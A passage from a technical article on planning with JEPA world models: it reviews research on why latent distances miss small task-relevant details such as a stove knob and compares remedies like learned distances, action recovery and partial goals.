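| Planner and distance | Maze | Wall with a door | Push-T | Metaworld, reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method, squared | 81.6 | 64.1 | 66.0 | 44.8 |
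| Cross-entropy method, absolute | 78.8 | 48.7 | 61.6 | 45.1 |
| Gradient descent, squared | 14.5 | 0.1 | 8.1 | 62.2 |

Gradient descent did best at reaching, where moving straight toward the goal steadily lowers the energy, but it almost never got through the door. The agent ran into the wall or settled at the edge of the picture, where every small change raised the energy. The latent was the same in all these runs, so neither a missing detail nor a change in the encoder can explain the difference.

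The distance also became less informative close to the goal. In Metaworld, models without the arm's position readings brought the arm near the target, where it swung back and forth. Terver and colleagues explain that small movements near the goal barely change the latent, and that the encoder records exact positions only roughly. The first explanation concerns how distance is measured and the second concerns missing information, but their test doesn't separate them. Adding the position readings to both the model and the energy improved the results.

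During one Metaworld task, the relative change in distance to the goal was about ten times smaller with the larger of two encoders. A larger encoder can record more about a scene and still give a flatter energy. On the real videos, however, larger encoders led to better planning.

### When a probe succeeds and the distance fails

Separating the two causes requires models whose latents contain the relevant information but whose distances ignore it. Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026) studied this in five simulated tasks in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*. For pairs of frames, they correlated the distance between the latents with the distance between the true states, such as a block's position and angle. A correlation of 1 means both distances rank the pairs in the same order, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

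LeWorldModel's correlations were low in most tasks, although probes accurately recovered most of the relevant state from its latents. To test whether the distance was the problem, Hu and colleagues trained two modified versions. *SCALE* adds a training term that makes latent distances follow state distances. The control instead learns to predict the state from the latent, which makes the state easy to read but doesn't require it to affect distances. Both use the simulator's state only during training. The success rates below are percentages, averaged over five search budgets.

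| Task | Correlation, LeWorldModel | Correlation, DINO-WM | Success, LeWorldModel | Success, SCALE | Success, control | Success, DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.13 | 0.70 | 63.9 | 68.3 | 69.1 | 51.7 |
| Reacher (arm control) | 0.18 | 0.46 | 78.8 | 81.4 | 80.0 | 73.3 |
| Cube (moving a cube) | 0.00 | 0.46 | 64.3 | 70.8 | 68.4 | 62.5 |
| Two-Room | 0.41 | 0.85 | 82.5 | 92.7 | 83.3 | 98.2 |
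| PointMaze | 0.52 | 0.50 | 80.9 | 83.4 | 78.7 | 90.4 |

SCALE beat LeWorldModel in all five tasks and the control in all but Push-T, where the control did slightly better. In Two-Room, making the state easier to read gained less than one point, while correcting the distance gained ten. This is good evidence that the shape of the distance matters separately from the information in the latent. The gains in the other tasks were between 2.5 and 6.5 points, so the distance explains only part of the failures.

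The correlations predict success poorly. In the cube task, LeWorldModel's correlation was zero, yet it succeeded 64 percent of the time. This may be because the correlation covers all sorts of pairs of frames, while the planner only compares end states it could reach from one starting point. On Push-T, DINO-WM had a much higher correlation than LeWorldModel but succeeded less often, and its prediction error was about eight times as large.

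Hu and colleagues prove a bound that contains both problems. It compares the plan the planner chooses from *M* candidates with the best one among them:

$$\text{excess} \le 2s_q\sqrt{M(1-\rho)}+\frac{2s_q}{s_z}\big(2C_zC_{\text{roll}}+C_{\text{roll}}^2\big)$$

- The excess is how much larger the squared distance to the goal is for the chosen plan, measured in the true state.
- $\rho$ is the correlation between the latent and true distances to the goal across the candidates, when the latents come from real end states.
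- $s_q$ and $s_z$ are the standard deviations of the true and the latent distances, both squared.
- $C_z$ is the largest latent distance from a real end state to the goal.
- $C_{\text{roll}}$ is the largest error in a predicted latent.

The first term is zero when the distances agree perfectly, and the second is zero when the predictions are exact. The bound describes the worst case and is very loose. With 800 candidates and a correlation of 0.99, the first term still allows an excess of 5.7 standard deviations.

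They also prove that a linear probe can recover the state perfectly even when the correlation is arbitrarily close to zero. In their construction, a few numbers in the latent carry the state and the rest vary independently of it. LeWorldModel's latent has 192 numbers. If three of them carried the state and all 192 varied equally, their formula would give a correlation of only 0.125. If those three varied half as much as the others, the correlation would drop to 0.03. SIGReg is designed to make the latent vary equally in every direction. A regulariser that prevents collapse can therefore leave an important feature with a small share of the energy, because the latent has many other directions.

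*A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the loss from planning in the latent space, averaged over starts and goals, is at most a constant times the square root of a measure of training error. The training objective makes the inner product of a predicted latent and a real latent reflect how likely an action is to lead from one picture to the other. For latents of length 1, a larger inner product means a smaller distance, so the plan with the lowest energy is also the most likely to reach the goal.

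This objective builds the right distance into the latent, and it includes a term that LeWorldModel and V-JEPA 2 lack. The error measure also includes whatever the latent is too small to represent, so reaching the lowest possible training loss is not enough. For multi-step plans, the proof assumes each action has one certain result, which excludes the leaves outside the window. It also defines success as reaching the exact goal image, so it doesn't distinguish the label from the leaves.

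### Irrelevant changes that alter the plan

In the invented example, the moved shadow cancelled out. An and colleagues tested whether irrelevant changes also cancel out in trained models. They added random noise to the pictures LeWorldModel received during each task, but left the goal picture clean. Success fell by 26 percentage points on the two-room task, 75 on Push-T, 41 on Reacher and 22 on the cube task.

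The same noise changed the energy by different amounts for different plans. The predictor starts from the altered latent and applies each candidate plan's movements to it, so the error can grow for one plan and shrink for another. In one Push-T model, noisy versions of a scene were typically 1.41 times as far from the clean version as the nearest different scene was. After eight predicted steps, the ratio was 1.86.

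An and colleagues measure this effect by running the predictor twice with the same actions, once from the clean pictures and once from the noisy ones, and recording how far the predictions drift apart. They prove that this drift limits how much the noise can change a plan's energy. For example, if a plan's predicted end state lies at a distance of 1 from the goal and the noise moves it by 0.1, its squared energy changes by at most 0.21. If the same limit holds for a competing plan, the noise cannot reverse their order when their energies differ by more than 0.42. A small detail such as the label would rarely create a gap that large.

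Training with noisy pictures restored much of the lost success. An and colleagues also checked whether this made the model lose differences that matter, by testing whether it still placed scenes with different true states further apart than noisy versions of the same scene. Of 108 trained models, 77 reduced their sensitivity to noise enough to meet the threshold, and all 77 kept the tested states apart. In the two-room task, the collapsed model was the least sensitive to noise of the models compared, but it kept only 7 percent of its tested pairs apart.

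These results show that a model can learn to ignore noise without losing the position of a block. The test covers only the states that the researchers chose to annotate, so a model could pass it while giving the same latent to two jars with different labels.

Random noise over the whole picture is also a harsher disturbance than a shadow that has moved since the morning, especially for a model that wasn't trained on noisy pictures. The size of the losses therefore doesn't carry over to the kitchen, but the same mechanism could apply there. An unwanted change in the current picture can alter the ranking of plans even when the robot can't influence that change.

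### Missing information or a badly shaped distance

To find out why a robot leaves the stove on, a researcher could test whether a probe can detect the stove's state from the embedding, and whether that state changes the energy, the distance between the embeddings of the end state and the goal image. The probe and the first energy comparison need only photographs of real end states, while tests on predicted end states need the predictor.

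| Cause | Probe on real photographs | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Not encoded | Can't read the knob | Equal for real end states with the knob on and off |
| Averaged out | Reads the knob | Differs for real end states, but not for predicted ones |
| Outweighed | Reads the knob | Differs, but by less than other mismatches |
| Poor search | Reads the knob | Lowest for a plan that the search never tries |

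For large features such as an object's position, the evidence suggests that a badly shaped distance is one cause of failure. Hu and colleagues could read the state from the latent, and planning improved when they changed how much weight the state had in the distance. Prediction errors and poor search also lowered success rates in these tasks, sometimes more than the distance did.

Missing information is the better explanation for some small or fast features, because probes could not find Pendharkar's unpredictable patch or the ball in Pong. However, both findings come from small models trained on simple scenes.

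V-JEPA 2's encoder lies between these cases. It records much more than the small models, and Terver and colleagues attribute its weaker planning to how it arranges information. But their tasks required the robot to reach and place things, not to set a knob or read a label. A latent of 360,000 numbers has plenty of room for such details, but other differences can easily outweigh them. The knob's setting is therefore more likely to be outweighed than missing from the latent. For the handwriting on the label, the evidence doesn't favour either explanation.

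## Ways to make a goal depend on a detail the training drops

A better distance may be enough if the encoder captures a detail, such as a stove knob, but the energy gives it too little weight. If the encoder never captured a detail, such as a label, a designer has to change the encoder's training or bring in information from outside the latent.

### Predicting several outcomes

LeCun's proposal gives the predictor an extra input for whatever the context doesn't determine. During training, the program searches for the value of this input that makes the prediction best fit the target. If a stove knob is hidden, one value would produce the latent of a stove that is on and another the latent of a stove that is off, so the predictor wouldn't have to predict the typical setting.

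The information the input can carry must be limited. Otherwise, it could carry the whole target latent, and the prediction would be perfect whatever the encoder did. LeCun's training criteria therefore include minimizing this information. The limit also affects which details benefit. Suppose the input can take only two values, and a knob causes 5 units of prediction error while a swaying tree causes 40. Training would use the two values for the tree because it causes more of the error.

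*VJEPA* predicts a probability distribution over latents instead of a single latent. This helps the planner judge actions with uncertain outcomes, which look too good when the predictor returns the mean and the energy squares the differences. In the earlier example, the better grip on the knob has a squared difference of 0.64 when computed from the mean prediction, but the squared difference after the attempt averages 1.6. If another plan were certain to leave the knob halfway, its squared difference would be 1. A planner using the mean prediction would choose the grip, while one using the average squared difference would choose the half-turn.

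A planner can estimate that average by drawing several outcomes from the distribution for each plan. With 800 candidate plans and 20 outcomes each, it needs 16,000 predictions per round.

Predicting a distribution helps the encoder less. Even the best distribution leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about a coin flip, so training still favours a fixed pattern. *VJEPA* reports that its models filtered out noisy distractors in a small artificial environment, which fits this argument. The same training might filter out an unpredictable cue that someone cared about.

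An extension, Bayesian JEPA, multiplies the predicted distribution by a second one that describes a goal or a constraint. For example, the dynamics might put the mug at 10 centimetres along the counter, give or take 2, while the goal puts it at 14, give or take 1. The product of the two bell curves is centred on 13.2. The goal distribution can be very wide for details that don't matter, such as the shadow, so that they hardly affect the result. But someone has to express the goal as a distribution over latents, and the numbers in a latent aren't labelled "mug" or "shadow".

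### A loss on the visible patches

In V-JEPA 2.1, Mur-Labadia and colleagues added a loss that compares the predictor's output for each visible patch with the latent the target encoder computes for that patch from the complete clip.

The predictor could minimize this loss by copying its input, so the weight of the new term matters. Mur-Labadia and colleagues divide the weight of each visible patch by the square root of its distance to the nearest hidden patch, so a patch four steps away counts half as much as one next to it.

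The table shows how the change affected a mid-sized encoder. Region labelling measures how well a linear probe outlines objects and surfaces in photographs. For depth, a lower error is better.

| Training | Region labelling | Depth error | Something-Something v2 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 22.2 | 0.682 | 72.8 | 82.2 |
| With the loss on visible patches | 33.8 | 0.474 | 62.5 | 72.6 |
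| With the loss on several layers as well | 38.6 | 0.463 | 72.1 | 80.8 |
| With more images, a larger encoder and higher resolution as well | 47.9 | 0.307 | 77.7 | 85.5 |

The loss on visible patches alone improved local information but lowered scores on each recognition task by about ten points. Applying both losses to several layers recovered most of those points. This trade-off supports the team's explanation that visible patches had been carrying information about the whole scene.

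Mur-Labadia and colleagues credit the small gains in the robot's grasping to better depth perception, which matters when the gripper has to move toward or away from the camera. Longer plans added to those gains but took 14 seconds to compute instead of 3.

This remedy uses no information about what the user wants, so it can't favour a detail because the user cares about it. The targets still come from the model's own target encoder, so if that encoder leaves out the handwriting on a label, the new loss doesn't train the model to keep it. Mur-Labadia and colleagues show a depth map with the clear outline of a traffic light, but we can't tell from an outline whether the latent contains the light's colour.

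*Human-JEPA* (2026) continues training an existing encoder on images and video of people and keeps the loss on visible patches. Its targets for those patches come from a frozen copy of the starting network, because the usual targets drift as the encoder changes. The frozen copy helps preserve local detail the starting network had, but it can't supply detail that network lacked.

### Making the latent reveal the robot's actions

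Another change to the training uses the robot's own movements. Oberweger, Schwingshackl and Murschitz (2026), in *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?*, trained small world models on point clouds, which are lists of positions in space like those a laser scanner records. One model used SIGReg to prevent collapse, and the other used a small extra network trained to infer the last five actions from the change in the latent. The network can do this only if the encoder includes the effects of those actions in the latent.

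| Task | Success with SIGReg | Success with action recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 87.0 | 100.0 |
| Reacher (arm control) | 80.4 | 77.6 |
| Push-T | 83.6 | 70.8 |
| Moving a cube | 66.0 | 83.4 |

Action recovery helped in two tasks and hurt in Push-T. It probably hurt there because of how it represented the block's angle. A linear probe explained 89 percent of the variation in the angle with SIGReg and 66 percent with action recovery. A more powerful probe explained almost all of it in both models, so the model trained with action recovery still encoded the angle, but in a form that was harder to decode linearly.

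Oberweger and colleagues also trained both models on 1,999 recordings of a real robot and probed their latents for the gripper's state. With action recovery, the probe predicted the gripper's position to within 2.1 centimetres, its orientation to within 7.9 degrees and its opening to within 1.1 centimetres. With SIGReg, the predicted position was off by 5.5 centimetres, and the latents contained hardly any information about orientation or opening.

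The designer needs a record of the robot's actions but doesn't need to know what anyone wants. This should help with the stove knob if the recordings show the robot turning knobs. It helps little with the jar's label, which doesn't change when the arm moves. When the actions were random, Pendharkar's objective of the same kind also missed a cue that the agent couldn't affect. Handwriting is also a problem for point clouds, because a flat label has no shape for the scanner to record.

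### Learning a distance from practice

If the detail is in the latent, a designer can leave the encoder unchanged and change how the planner compares latents. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) does this with a frozen I-JEPA encoder. In its main task, a ball has to reach a goal that may be in another room, behind a wall with a doorway. When the ball is just across the wall from the goal, the usual energy can be low because the picture looks similar to the goal image, even though the ball still has a long way to go.

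They placed an *adapter*, a small network, between the latents and the distance:

$$c(z,z_g)=\frac{1}{ND}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\big(A(z_i)_j-A(z_{g,i})_j\big)^2$$

- $z$ is the predicted latent at the end of a plan, and $z_g$ is the goal latent.
- $N$ is the number of patches, and $D$ is the number of values per patch.
- $A$ is the adapter, which transforms the latent of each patch.

The adapter starts out by returning its input unchanged, so the first plans use the ordinary energy. The training then works outward from the goal:

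1. The ball starts close to the goal, where the ordinary energy is usually a good guide. The planner steers it, and the program records the frames and whether the ball arrived.
2. From each successful run, the program takes pairs of frames and trains the adapter to give the later frame the lower energy.
3. The program adds starting points farther from the goal and repeats the first two steps with the improved energy.

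The training penalises the adapter unless the later frame's energy is lower than the earlier frame's by at least a set margin. With a margin of 0.1, energies of 0.50 for the earlier frame and 0.45 for the later one are in the right order but still give a penalty of 0.05.

In 50 test cases with new goals, the number of successes rose from 27 to 49. When the goal was in the other room, it rose from 6 to 24 of 25, and in a U-shaped maze, from 41 to 48 of 50. The encoder, predictor and search were the same in both conditions, so the distance accounts for the difference.

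Mylonas and Spyropoulos also moved the wall and the doorway without retraining the adapter, and checked whether positions with a shorter route to the goal had lower energy. For pairs of positions in the room opposite the goal, the ordinary energy ranked 48.5 percent correctly, about as well as guessing, while the adapted energy ranked 77.1 percent correctly.

The user specifies what they want through the success test. If a run counts as successful only when the mug is in place and the stove is off, successful runs that begin with the stove on will end with it off, and the adapter can learn to give the knob more weight. A test that checks only the mug doesn't train the adapter to do this.

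The practice may be harder to scale. If each of a ball's two coordinates needs 10 starting values, 100 starts cover the space, but a scene with six such quantities would need a million. Mylonas and Spyropoulos list this growth as a limitation.

### Counting the steps to the goal

In *Temporal-Distance-JEPA*, Bai and Xiong (2026) learn the distance from recordings, without practice runs or rewards. They train LeWorldModel with an additional network that estimates how many steps separate two frames of the same recording. For frames 3 and 11, the target is 8 steps. The estimate can differ by direction, which suits tasks that are harder one way than the other, such as emptying a jar and refilling it.

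A distance measured in steps could help with details that cover few patches. If turning the stove knob takes as many steps as moving the mug a short way, the two would count about equally, even though the mug fills more of the picture. The experiments didn't involve such details, so this is a reasoned guess.

The results depend on the task. In the two-room task, all attempts with the learned distance succeeded, against 97.4 percent for LeWorldModel. In Push-T, 69.0 percent succeeded with the learned distance and 86.0 percent with the ordinary distance between the same model's latents. Yet the learned distance correlated better with the number of steps (0.91 against 0.79).

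Most of the Push-T failures came after the arm had touched the block. Bai and Xiong explain that the last adjustments of position and angle depend more on local geometry than on overall progress. Small adjustments probably take few steps, so a distance measured in steps gives them little weight. Switching to the ordinary distance near the block brought the success rate to only 77.6 percent.

They therefore use the learned distance for moving and reaching, and the ordinary distance for pushing and for handling a cube. The additional training still improved the latents for the cube task, raising success with the ordinary distance from 68.0 to 82.2 percent. The designer has to know which kind of task the robot faces, and the recordings have to show people or programs making progress toward the kinds of goals the user will set.

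### Shaping the encoder by the value of reaching a goal

In *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026) train the encoder itself so that the distance between two latents approximates the cost of getting from one state to the other. Every step that doesn't end at the goal costs 1, and later steps count slightly less. The highest success rate came from a distance that can differ between going from one state to another and going back.

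| Training of the encoder | Wall, small movements | Wall, large movements | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, with a target encoder | 46 | 43 | 4 |
| Prediction, with a regulariser like VICReg | 55 | 89 | 54 |
| Cost of reaching the goal | 71 | 96 | 63 |
| Cost of reaching the goal, plus prediction | 61 | 85 | 43 |

Adding the prediction error to the encoder's training lowered success in all three settings. The two objectives may favour different features, although the experiment didn't identify which ones changed.

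Since this method trains the encoder, it can in principle keep a detail that prediction alone would drop. If the stove is off in the goal state, a state with the stove on is not the goal, and the distance between them should reflect the work of turning the knob. But every difference from the goal state counts in the same way, so a kitchen with the right mug and jar but different leaves outside would also fall short of the goal. This problem didn't arise in the test environments, which contained only a moving agent and walls.

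The method is also biased in environments with random outcomes, as Destrade and colleagues acknowledge. Its training gives the most weight to outcomes that turned out better than expected, so a lucky result can look like one the robot could achieve on purpose. They expect training by prediction to work better when outcomes are random.

Distant goals are difficult too, because discounting compresses large distances. If each step counts 2 percent less than the one before, the first step adds 1 to the distance, but the 101st adds only 0.13. Small errors in the latent can then reverse the ranking of faraway states.

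### What no distance can restore

None of these distances helps if the encoder gives the kitchen the same latent whether the stove is on or off. The two scenes then have the same energy, however many practice runs were used to train the adapter. More labels don't help either, because fitting them would require two different outputs for the same input.

In practice, the two latents may differ slightly, say by 0.2. An adapter can multiply that difference by ten, but it also multiplies the predictor's error in the same direction. If that error is typically 0.3, the result is a difference of 2 with an error of 3. Amplification helps when differences in other features, such as the arm, outweigh the knob's, but it doesn't help with errors in predicting the knob itself.

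The missing information can come from a second model. Oberweger and colleagues scored the same candidate plans with two models, one trained on point clouds and one on camera images, and added the two scores. The combination did best in five of eight comparisons. A separate text reader could supply the label's wording, which the main encoder lacks, but a designer would first have to know that the wording matters.

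### A goal that fixes only part of the scene

The remedies so far mostly assume a complete image of the goal. But many different scenes would satisfy a person who wants the mug beside the sink. The arm could end up on the left or the right, and the shadow could fall anywhere. Each of these scenes has its own latent, so the request doesn't determine the single goal latent that the planner needs to compute the energy.

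Oberweger and colleagues train a network to produce a full goal latent from the latent of the current scene and the wanted coordinates, such as the position of a cube. The training data are pairs of frames from the same recording. The network gets the first frame's latent and the cube's position in the later frame, and has to output the later frame's latent. At planning time, its output replaces the encoded goal, and the encoder, predictor and planner don't change.

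Most details that the request doesn't specify come from the current latent. In the kitchen, the goal would therefore include today's shadow instead of the one in the morning's photograph, so the robot would not try to change the shadow.

Where things can change between the two frames, the network has the same problem as a JEPA's predictor. If the arm might finish on the left or the right, a network trained on squared errors returns an average latent that may match no real scene. Oberweger and colleagues therefore also tested a network that generates one plausible latent instead of the average. The table gives success rates for moving a cube with the action-recovery model. Planning toward a complete scan of the goal scene succeeded in 84.2 percent of attempts.

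| Input to the network | Average latent | One generated latent |
|---|---|---|
| Cube position only | 72.0 | 78.8 |
| Cube position and current latent | 82.4 | 83.2 |

Without the current latent, the network lacks the arm's position, and success drops. In the other three tasks, the request specified the state of everything that moved, and the current latent made little difference.

Filling the gaps from the current scene means assuming that the user wants everything else left alone. That is usually right for someone who asks only for the mug. If the stove was off, the goal includes the stove being off, so the robot has a reason to turn it off again if the knob is accidentally knocked. But if the stove was on, the goal includes leaving it on, even if the person assumed that tidying the kitchen included turning it off.

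The person could add the knob's setting to the request, but the network can use it only if the training data recorded it. The encoder also has to represent the setting, because otherwise "knob on" and "knob off" lead to the same goal latent.

### The price of stating what matters

Learning from prediction alone was meant to avoid having to specify during training which details matter. Most remedies that can favour a particular detail require this specification in some form, but the amount they need varies widely.

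| Method | What tells the system what matters | Amount in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Mylonas and Spyropoulos | Whether each run reached the goal | 6,121 runs with the wall, 632 in the maze |
| Destrade and colleagues | Goal states taken from recordings | 1,000 recordings per environment |
| Oberweger and colleagues | Coordinates of the relevant objects | Annotations for the training frames |
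| Pendharkar's reward-grounded JEPA | Reward labels | 2 percent of steps was barely enough |
| Tian and colleagues' tuned encoder | A user's rankings of robot behaviour | 20 sets of videos per task |

Most of these figures come from simulators, where a statement is easy to check because the program already tracks the position of the ball or the cube. In a kitchen, a person or another model would have to check whether the stove was off after each run, and someone would have to reset the scene. Thousands of runs would be impractical for one household's wish. Twenty rankings are manageable, but a user with many wishes would have to repeat the work unless the features carried over between tasks.

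Saying "mug here, stove off, this jar" takes a few seconds. Connecting those words to differences in the latent takes more work, and how much depends on when the designer learns that a detail matters. If the encoder already captures the knob's position, the designer can add an adapter or a partial goal after training, using data about knobs. If it doesn't, the designer has to retrain the encoder or add another one, since it's hardly possible to collect examples in advance for every detail that some household might care about.

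An encoder that keeps more detail would leave the choice of which details matter until a goal is specified. Pixel reconstruction kept the disputed patch in all of Pendharkar's tests, so a distance measure chosen later could have used it. But the predictor would also have to predict the leaves, and the adapter would have to suppress more irrelevant differences in the energy. Keeping more detail may still be worthwhile for the handwriting on a jar, since a poorly encoded label can be given more weight later.
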